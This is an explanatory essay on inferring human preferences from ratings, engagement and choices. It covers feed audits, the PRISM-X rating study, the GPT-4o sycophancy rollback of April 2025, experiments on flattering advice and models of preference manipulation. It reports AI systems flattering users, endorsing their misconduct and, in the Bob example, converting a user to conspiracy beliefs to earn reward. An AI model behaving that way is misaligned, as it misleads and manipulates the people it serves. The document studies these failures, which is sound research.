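Reflection may not make people more open to their political opponents. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own race or religion mostly by reflex, but their own political side partly on purpose.

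When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, the feed contained far less hostility and did not show users more posts from their own political side. They had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by political opponents.

The audit covers a single moment in 2023, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also can't show whether the algorithm changed anyone's opinions for long. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political groups after two weeks to three months. That experiment could not detect whether people write angrier posts once they learn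 that anger gets attention.

### Four assistants, two years later

Developers of assistants can collect explicit ratings as well as engagement. *PRISM-X* tested what happens when they train on those ratings. In September 2025, the researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person compared four assistants without knowing which was which:

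- an ordinary version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model
- the same model after further training on the ratings of all PRISM participants together
- the same model after further training that also learned a short code for each person from that person's own ratings
- a Llama model whose prompt contained a description of the person, based either on demographics alone or also on a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's earlier ratings and conversations.

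Participants had four sets of conversations, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each set, they wrote one opening message, saw answers from four assistants and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them out of 100 and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

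| Assistant | Favourite first answer | Rating, compared with ordinary model | Weekly price, compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Also trained on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on ratings clearly worked, including for conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original dataset did not cover. Most of the benefit came from what people have in common. A person's own ratings added only 1.5 points out of 100 and did not significantly change which assistant people ranked first after the full conversation.

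The assistants that received a written profile gave the shortest answers, which explains much of their poor result in the last row. They were also small by 2025 standards, and the researchers expect larger models to make better use of a profile. The last row therefore does not show that written profiles are ineffective.

Participants' stated preferences were stable. When they saw the description of a good assistant they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although most were using AI much more often by then.

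### The traits that ratings reward

Training also lengthened the assistants' first answers to about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 57%. The assistant trained on individual ratings still had an advantage over the ordinary model after the researchers controlled for length, so longer answers don't fully explain that advantage.

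The researchers had another language model score every assistant's conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. They then estimated how much participants valued each trait, holding length and the other traits constant. Multiplying a trait's score by this estimate gives a rough idea of how much the trait contributed to the trained assistants' ratings.

| Trait | Change with training | Rating points for each point of the trait | Product |
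|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend, for instance by claiming to have had the same experiences as the user. Nobody varied these traits separately, so the products are only approximate. They suggest that people mostly, and sensibly, rewarded specific advice, which is usually better than platitudes, but that they also rewarded sycophancy about half as much. A reward based on overall ratings cannot separate the two. If Dana rates a reply highly because it suggests a good time for a meeting and praises her dedication, training makes both more likely.

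Participants' behaviour often differed from their judgements. In 72% of cases, a participant would pay most for the assistant she rated highest. But the assistant she wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched her explicit judgements only 30–39% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. Participants rated the assistant trained on everyone's ratings above the ordinary model, yet they gave it no more attention. One reason may be that people write more to an assistant that keeps misunderstanding them.

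Even the explicit judgements were noisy. When participants ranked and rated the same four conversations, the one they ranked highest was also the one they rated highest only 69% of the time.

The researchers also asked how acceptable people found different ways of learning about them. Active methods, in which people state their preferences or rate answers, scored 74 out of 100 on average. Passive methods, in which a system infers preferences from data such as demographics, chat history or psychological characteristics, scored 52.5. People found passive methods more useful than comfortable, so a developer may have reason to ask people for their preferences even when inferring them works well.

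### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*PRISM-X* measured modest increases in sycophancy in small research models. OpenAI had already released an update with a larger increase in April 2025, to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

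OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

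OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably and changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to block releases over such problems even when user trials look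 good.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that signal caused. In the trial, ratings, comparisons and usage all favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, so users' approval on several measures did not mean that the model was good for them. These measures all recorded people's responses soon after they had used the model, so they could all share the same bias.

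### Experiments on flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how sycophantic advice about personal conflicts affects the people who read it, which OpenAI's account does not show. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

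The Decoder describes an exchange from the research in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was acceptable. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

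In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read either a sycophantic answer or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models did, and another to endorse them less often. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

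| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic version more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects remained when the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. One possible reason is that the sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

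The experiment on people's own conflicts is the more relevant one, and its effect on willingness to make amends was much smaller. It compared two assistants with each other, so part of the difference may be because the critical one made people more apologetic than they would have been alone. It also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The researchers heard only one side of each story, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Still, the version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches similar conclusions.

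These results are a problem for learning from ratings even if people do enjoy being told they are right. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants to know whether she behaved badly, and an assistant that always reassures her can't tell her. Her high rating shows that she liked the answer but not that it was accurate, because she asked without knowing whether she had behaved badly.

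### When the assistant changes the person

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment rated the assistant after it had influenced their view of the conflict. Someone who now believed she was right could easily think the assistant had given good advice when it told her so. The ratings therefore partly reflected the conversation's effect on the participants.

Micah Carroll and colleagues give a general account of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They let the hidden objective θ change in response to what the machine does, as Kanwal and Tran do, and ask which version of the person should judge the result. In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to normal.

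Before his conversion, Bob values each conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he values each conspiracy theory at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose he starts as an unbeliever and the system acts five times.

| Who judges all five actions | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | 50 | 300 | Show |
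| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 | Show |
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 | Leave alone |
| Bob as he would be without the system | 50 | −500 | Leave alone |

In the first row, the system loses 100 by converting Bob and then gains 100 from each of the next four actions. In the second row, the converted Bob approves of everything, including his own conversion.

Common training methods resemble some of these rows. A recommender system that maximises total clicks over time uses Bob's judgement at each moment, because each click reflects what he wants when he makes it. A chatbot trained on people's opinions of answers they have just read comes closer to using Bob's judgement at the end. This training rewards it for persuading them that the answer is good.

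Relying on Bob's initial judgement protects him here only because he did not believe in conspiracy theories at the start. If he had, the system would keep showing them to him, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a therapy chatbot learns a client's preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy thoughts, and goes on encouraging those thoughts.

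They consider four other objectives. One is to look only at the next action, so that the system has nothing to gain from Bob's later opinions. It would leave an unbelieving Bob alone but keep a believing Bob supplied. Another is to maximise his satisfaction at each moment while forbidding any change to how his preferences would have developed without the system, which again means leaving him alone. Developers could also decide which Bob is the real one and serve only him, but nothing in the model determines which one that is. Finally, the system could act only when every possible Bob would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out the conversion, since the unbelieving Bob objects to it.

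The last rule is less attractive in a different case. Suppose a digital trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. To get both results, a developer needs a reason other than their satisfaction to trust Diana's values after she exercises more than Bob's after he comes to believe.

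Bob and Diana are invented, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows how people's preferences will change. Newer experiments give some evidence that this kind of influence happens. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a conversation of only eight rounds changed how people judged their own conduct. *PRISM-X* found that when an assistant became more sycophantic, the user's next message tended to be slightly more sycophantic too, and that the assistant responded to sycophantic users in the same way. Most users, however, showed very little sycophancy.

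The researchers also repeated *PRISM-X* with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the four assistants, but the pattern of influence differed. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the assistant became less so. Developers who test an assistant on simulated users, as Laidlaw and colleagues mostly did in Minecraft, could miss changes that would occur with real people.

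### In defence of choices

Someone who believes in learning from choices can accept most of this evidence but object to how Milli and colleagues treat survey answers as the more reflective measure. A user may say she doesn't want angry political posts because she likes to think of herself as above them. She also had to answer questions about 20 posts in a row, and may have been tired by the end. The feed based on people's answers hid their political opponents' posts, so learning from what people say can lead to a bad result too.

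The defender can also say that Twitter learned from the wrong choices. People choose which accounts to follow, and Twitter let them switch to the chronological feed. They make these choices more deliberately than they decide how long to look at a post. But algorithms influence deliberate choices as well. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so over time even the chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm's selections.

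Another defence is that developers have measured choices over too short a period. Carroll and colleagues discuss clickbait, which gets immediate clicks but later makes users trust the site less. A system that plans one step ahead selects clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

But a longer horizon can also favor manipulation. If Bob's system acts only twice, converting him gives a total of 0 and leaving him alone gives 20. With three actions, the totals are 100 and 30, so converting him becomes the better policy. A longer horizon helps when the user eventually notices the harm and acts on it, but makes things worse when the harm is a change in what the user wants, because the changed user doesn't complain.

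Return visits may be a better measure of what people value than time spent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users decide on reflection whether to open an app, even if impulse then keeps them there. Milli and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Agarwal and colleagues that estimates what people value on reflection from the timing of their return visits. The method needs no survey, which helps because platforms rarely know users' stated preferences about particular posts.

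Counting return visits could help with a feed that people regret scrolling through, since they may stay away the next day. It is less promising for flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic assistant, so a developer using this measure would probably have favoured it. However, they said this straight after the conversation. Someone who took the assistant's advice, refused to apologise and lost a friend might not go back, but the experiments were too short to show this.

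## Can a system tell a mistake from a preference?

A longer experiment would have shown which people went back to the sycophantic assistant, but not which of them were mistaken to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. However much a system observes, it also needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want.

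### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann's first premise is that behaviour has two hidden causes. One is the person's reward function, R. The other is her way of pursuing it, which they call her planner, p, and which includes all her skills, biases and habits. Together they determine what she does:

p(R) = what she would do in every possible situation

The paper makes the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the right-hand side perfectly and so can predict everything she will do. It would learn nothing more by watching her for longer. It only has to work out p and R.

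The next premise is that many pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. Three of them fit Dana's acceptances equally well.

| What Dana wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Evening meetings (+1 for each) | She always picks the best option | Accepts |
| Free evenings (−1 for each meeting) | She always picks the worst option | Accepts |
| Nothing (0 either way) | She accepts invitations out of habit | Accepts |

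Any other reward function fits too, since some planner would turn it into the same behaviour. The three pairs predict the same behaviour from Dana but imply different actions for the assistant. It should book more meetings if she wants them, decline them if she wants free evenings, and can do either if she wants nothing.

Compromising doesn't solve the assistant's problem. Suppose accepting and refusing could each be worth anything from −1 to +1 to her. If the assistant always accepts, it could lose 2 per invitation compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, it could still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Everitt and colleagues' general version of this result, which is that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

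When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. The last premise is that this does not work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That program must contain enough information to reproduce Dana's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour alone.

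All three pairs come close to this minimum. The program that treats Dana's behaviour as habit needs only the behaviour and a reward of zero for everything. A program in which she wants whatever she does needs two more lines, one that gives a point to each action she takes and one that picks the action with the most points. Two minus signs turn this into a program in which she wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

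A more sensible account might be that Dana usually wants free evenings but finds it hard to refuse her manager. This account has to specify when she makes mistakes and how large they are, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that it needs a longer program. One of their reasons is that human biases are full of odd details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

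The conjecture is plausible, but much of the argument holds without it. Even if the sensible account were the shortest, two minus signs would turn it into an account of nearly the same length in which Dana has the opposite values. This result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account takes a single character, but they would already need to know which account was sensible.

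Hardly anyone would believe that Dana always picks the worst option. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can reject this idea because they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, such as that people generally try to get what they want. These assumptions don't come from observation, but they let people judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. On this argument, machines could still learn what people value, provided developers build in some assumptions of this kind.

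### Reward functions that fit the same best behaviour

Even when a person never makes mistakes, their choices can fit more than one reward function. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what the person should do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the ranking of all possible courses of action. These include rescaling all rewards, adding bonuses that later penalties cancel, and shifting reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward.

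Shifts of the last kind can matter when circumstances change. Suppose a commuter drives to work, which is worth 7 to her, instead of taking a train that is late half the time. One reward function gives the train 10 when it is punctual and 0 when it is late. Another gives it 5 either way. Both make the train worth 5 on average, so both explain why she drives. If the trains become reliable, she should switch under the first reward function but keep driving under the second.

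Her next choice would then show which was right. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing someone who chooses perfectly in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. It can't resolve Dana's case, because each explanation in the table fits anything she does in a new environment.

### Wrong models of human error

A developer may assume that people mostly pursue what they want, but describe their mistakes slightly wrongly. Skalse and Abate show that the effect of this error depends on which model of choice the system uses. If the system assumes that people always choose the best option, any departure from that assumption can lead it to the wrong conclusion about what they value. But given unlimited data, a system that uses the logistic choice rule still correctly identifies the best option as long as people choose that option more often than any other.

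The driver took the ring road on seven mornings out of ten, so the rule would probably be right that she likes it best, even if her other choices did not follow the formula. But if the ring road closed, the system would need to rank the town centre and the motorway correctly too. A wrong β is the only error that is certain not to change the rule's full ranking.

Dana's choices may not meet even the weaker condition. If she wants free evenings but usually gives in to her manager, her most frequent choice is not her best one. More data would only make the system more confident that she wants the meetings.

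A wrong β is tolerable in Skalse and Abate's analysis because they assume unlimited choices and no other evidence, in which case the error just rescales every reward. A small change in β reversed the earlier conclusion about Dana because her assistant had to weigh three acceptances against an instruction, and β determined how much the acceptances counted.

Other errors can be much more harmful. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all courses of action identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite order). If the system is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world, the standard models cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and her true one is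 below 0.5.

Suppose Dana must give up an evening worth 90 to attend a meeting that will bring her a benefit worth 101 next week. She counts next week's benefits at 90% of their value, so the meeting is worth 0.9 × 101 − 90 = 0.9 to her. An observer knows what the evening is worth and correctly infers the meeting's net value of 0.9 from her choices, but thinks she counts future benefits at 91%. It therefore estimates the benefit at about 99.9. At her real rate, that estimate would make the meeting worth about −0.1, so an assistant using it would decline a meeting she wants.

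The error is serious here because a large downside and a large benefit nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate's guarantees fail because the system has to allow for every possible reward function, including ones like this. They suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might help, but a developer could rule out the right one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the reward function grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, a more accurate model of the person would reliably lead to better inferences. One of the conditions is that a single reward function fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true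 in practice.

Simulations suggest that a wrong model of how people choose leads to errors about what they value in ordinary cases too. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a system that was given a simulated person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed the logistic rule. Assuming the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. The system that assumes the logistic rule infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

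Recent results are mixed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a person who behaves as if she had a slightly different reward function from her real one. A system that learns from her does about as well in new environments as her own behaviour would. This is reassuring for small, consistent mistakes, but the system inherits them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is less reassuring, though it concerns mistakes about a person's objective rather than about how she errs. It describes a simple environment in which even slightly confusing what people want with what helps them get it leads to severe failures. For example, if Dana accepts meetings only to finish a project, an assistant that thinks she values meetings for themselves might keep booking them after the project ends.

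### Inferring preferences and biases together

A system can consider several kinds of error, rather than assuming one, and infer which of them a person is making. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. They model present bias by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias.

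With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

In their main example, Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to where she set off. Her route therefore suggests that she preferred the café and gave in to temptation. Beth has similar tastes but knows the doughnuts would tempt her, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

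The system assigns a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, bias and random error, and updates these probabilities based on the route a person takes. It can consider, for example, that Beth was heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed. When someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the system put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A version that didn't account for present bias concluded that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error.

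Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with human judgements. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route after seeing evidence that she liked the café. They rated explanations involving temptation highest. Other participants, who had no such evidence, wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop. The system favoured the same three explanations as this second group.

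The comparison was less conclusive for the person who chose doughnuts twice. Of 50 judges, 54% thought she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of 7 percentage points, though if each judge answered once, it should be about 14. Either way, the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges shows that the system's assumptions resemble those people use about each other, but it can't show that the system is right, because Alice and Beth are fictional and the judges also had to guess their preferences.

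One of these assumptions is that people plan sensibly apart from a few known biases. Evans and colleagues don't consider the possibility that Alice hates doughnuts and always picks what she hates. Among the explanations they do consider, the result depends on how likely the system initially assumes large random errors to be. If it assigns them a lower starting probability, the probability that the person preferred the café rises above 0.59.

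*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes instead that impulse and deliberation combine according to a specific formula. Under that assumption, a system can infer the deliberate ranking from choices among three options but not from choices between two, because adding a third option changes the odds between the other two in a way that depends on that ranking. Many methods also assume that a person's biases stay fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption, which matters if Dana is still finding out what evening meetings are like.

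### Testing people for a bias

A system could also change someone's circumstances and see how she reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly picks an option, sees whether it works and learns from the result. If she always misremembers a fixed share of results, an observer who sees only her choices can be unable to distinguish her from an unbiased user in different circumstances.

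Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, but a customer remembers a fifth of the bad meals as good. She will behave as if 60% of its meals were good. An observer who doesn't know how good the meals are can't distinguish her from someone with an accurate memory whose restaurant serves good meals 60% of the time. In simulations, programs designed to tell the two kinds of user apart did no better than guessing, even after 800 choices.

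Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. If she is convinced that the restaurant is good, she discounts bad meals and keeps going back. An observer can detect this bias by making her favourite option fail repeatedly and seeing whether she gives up on it, as an unbiased user would. In the simulations, 16 consecutive failures were enough to distinguish biased users from unbiased ones fairly reliably.

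Biechy and colleagues consider this test far too disruptive for real users and argue that nobody should fabricate results. The test also works only if the user must be either the biased one or the unbiased one. Someone who goes to the same restaurant out of habit would also keep going after 16 bad meals, and the test would wrongly indicate that she still thought the restaurant was good.

### Competence in known tasks

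Developers could learn how people make mistakes from tasks where the goal is clear, then apply that knowledge to other tasks. The Minecraft researchers did something similar when they recorded players building houses they had been assigned. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work from 2019 that starts with a model close to the logistic rule and adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic errors.

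Suppose Dana has to find the earliest time when five colleagues are free, and she gets it right 95% of the time. This rules out the idea that she always picks the worst option, but only if she wanted to find the earliest time, which the developer assumes because someone asked her to. The developer must also assume that she chooses in the same way when the developer doesn't know her goal. Her success at reading calendars, which requires attention, is little evidence of how well she can refuse her manager, which requires nerve.

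In principle, a system could look at how people reach decisions as well as what they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her brain activity would show which explanation is right, but only to someone who could tell which part of it represented her goal and which part represented the odds.

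### Return visits

Later behaviour can seem more trustworthy because the temptation has passed. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose visits become more frequent when the value of what she sees is above a threshold, and less frequent when it is below. If she returns after four days, then three, then two, the model implies that she is getting enough value from the service.

The inference assumes that the user decides whether to return based on how much she valued her last visit. A growing habit would produce the same pattern even if the visits were worth nothing to her, just as a smoker goes back to the shop every day out of habit. Agarwal and colleagues' method also needs some reason to treat returning as more deliberate than scrolling.

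Regret has a similar weakness as evidence of a mistake. If Dana cancels two of her three meetings the next morning, an assistant might conclude that accepting those two was a mistake. To conclude this, it has to assume that she judges better in the morning, but she may have been right to accept them and then cancelled because she was tired.

### Statements about one's own mistakes

Asking Dana whether she accepted the meetings by mistake doesn't settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always picked the worst option, she would pick the worst answer too, and if she acted purely from habit, she would answer from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people often fail to notice their own biases.

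Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that Dana wants free evenings and that she wants the meetings. She says that she wants free evenings. If r is the probability that her statement matches what she wants, whichever that is, then

P(she wants free evenings | she says so) = r / (r + (1 − r)) = r

Her statement that she wants free evenings breaks the tie only because the assistant has already assumed something about how reliable she is. If it assumes she is right 80% of the time, it becomes 80% confident that she wants them. If it assumes 50%, it learns nothing, and if it assumes 20%, it concludes she probably wants the meetings.

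Asking her how reliable she is raises the same problem. The assistant could compare her past statements with her choices, but it would have to assume that those choices were not mistakes.

Still, the assumption that people are usually right about what they want is modest, and far easier to defend than a detailed theory of Dana's biases. Under that assumption, many statements can add up to strong evidence. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, ten statements that she wants free evenings raise the probability that she does to 98%. But if all ten come from the same wish to look like someone who guards her evenings, the last nine add no evidence.

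## What an assistant should do when words and choices conflict

Dana has told her assistant to keep her evenings free, but she has accepted three evening meetings, and a fourth invitation is waiting. The assistant can't put off the decision until it knows what her words and choices show, because leaving the invitation unanswered also has consequences.

### The fourth invitation

The four views lead to different advice for the assistant. The table has two rows for critics who take neither words nor choices at face value, one for considered preferences and one for agreed standards.

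| What the assistant goes by | What it does | What would change its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices | Accepts, because she accepted the last three | She starts cancelling or declining evening meetings |
| Her words | Declines, because her instruction still stands | She deletes the instruction or adds an exception |
| Both, as evidence of θ | Accepts if refusing costs her nothing, declines if refusing embarrasses her | Evidence about her embarrassment, or more words and choices |
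| Her considered preferences | Discounts any acceptance she made without seeing the hour, and follows the rest of the evidence | Evidence that she saw the hour and had time to think |
| Agreed standards | Keeps to any limit she and her manager have agreed, or explains the conflict and leaves the decision to her | A new agreement |

All of these views allow the assistant to ask her, but they disagree about how much her answer would settle.

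### When to ask

A question interrupts Dana, so the assistant should ask one only if her answer could change what it does. Suppose again that accepting is worth +1 to her if her career matters more and −1 if her evenings matter more, and that declining is worth 0.

When the model left out embarrassment, the probability that her evenings matter more, P(E), was 0.31. Accepting without asking is then worth 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 on average. If the assistant knew the truth, it would accept only when her career mattered more, which would raise the average to 0.69, so a truthful answer adds 0.31. When the model included embarrassment, P(E) was 0.58. If the assistant didn't ask, it would decline, which is worth 0, and a truthful answer would raise the average to 0.42.

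The assistant should ask her when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption. In this example, the value of a truthful answer equals the probability that the assistant would otherwise make the wrong decision, so it is highest when P(E) is near 0.5. For an assistant that didn't know whether refusing embarrassed her, P(E) was 0.54, so a truthful answer was worth 0.46.

These figures are upper bounds, because Dana's answer is only another statement. If it is correct with probability r, whichever she really wants, then

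value of asking = r − max(P(E), 1 − P(E))

or zero if this is negative. With r = 0.8, asking is worth 0.11 at P(E) = 0.31 and 0.22 at P(E) = 0.58. If r is below 0.69, the assistant that leaves out embarrassment gains nothing by asking, because its own guess is more likely to be right than her answer.

The value of asking also depends on the question. If the assistant asks whether Dana still wants her evenings free, and a "yes" doubles the odds for E as her original instruction did, P(E) rises from 0.31 to 0.47. The assistant would still accept the meeting, so it had no reason to ask. Dana might give a more reliable answer to "Do you want to take this call at seven on Thursday?", because she can picture that evening.

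However, an answer about Thursday may not help with the next invitation. If ten similar invitations are coming and her priorities stay the same, a truthful answer that covers all of them is worth up to 3.1. A sensible compromise is to ask a concrete question about a type of meeting, such as "Should I accept when your manager invites you to something after six?"

Higher stakes can change both the default and the value of asking. Suppose the meeting falls on her daughter's birthday, and accepting it is worth −5 if her evenings matter more. Even at P(E) = 0.31, accepting is now worth −0.86 on average, so the assistant should decline if it can't reach her. A truthful answer from her is worth 0.69, more than twice as much as before.

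### Lapses, changes of mind and exceptions

Dana may have broken a rule she still wants, changed her mind about it, or made an exception she never wrote down. Her calendar looks the same in all three cases, but the assistant should respond differently to each.

| What happened | Evidence for it | Response to the next evening invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | She accepted in a hurry, cancelled later or repeated the rule | Remind her of the rule, or decline |
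| Change of mind | Her circumstances changed first, and she now accepts evening meetings of every kind | Accept, and ask whether to delete the rule |
| Exception | The meetings she accepted have something in common, and she still declines others | Accept only if the meeting has that feature |

Suppose Dana would cancel half of the meetings she accepted in a lapse, but only a tenth of those she accepted for other reasons. If her decisions to cancel are independent, she keeps all three with probability 0.13 after lapses and 0.73 otherwise. If she keeps them, lapses are therefore a much less likely explanation, but the assistant still can't tell whether she changed her mind or made an exception. To find out, it needs to see how she responds to a different kind of evening meeting, such as one her manager didn't arrange.

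An assistant can also look for evidence in old conversations. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), the usual tests of an assistant's memory reward it for retrieving what a user once said, as if that always stayed true. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants notice changes. Its simulated users change their preferences after recorded life events, sometimes without saying so. The old preference is among the possible answers, so an assistant that picks it has failed to update. If Dana had mentioned her new project, a good assistant might suspect, before she said so, that her rule about evenings was out of date.

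Many assistants retrieve whichever old messages most resemble the current request. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user whose food preferences changed over time. A memory that retrieved records by resemblance could not give outdated ones less weight. It scored 0.18 lower on her 20 tasks than a memory in which a language model kept an updated summary.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, propose judging an old message by how much it helps the assistant find the right answer:

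value of a message = log P(right answer | question, message) − log P(right answer | question)

Suppose the right answer is to accept the fourth meeting, and the assistant gives this a probability of 0.25 before it reads any old messages. If a message about the new project raises the probability to 0.75, the message's value is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.1. A message in which Dana says she loves quiet evenings is closer to the topic, but if it lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.2, its value is about −0.2, and the assistant should leave it out.

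The right answer is available during training but not when the system is in use, so Qin and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages would help. With one of the two language models they tried, the method averaged 84.9% on four sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 65.6% for the best rival memory system and 64.1% for reading the user's whole history. They trained the prediction model on other questions from the same four sets, which may explain part of the method's advantage.

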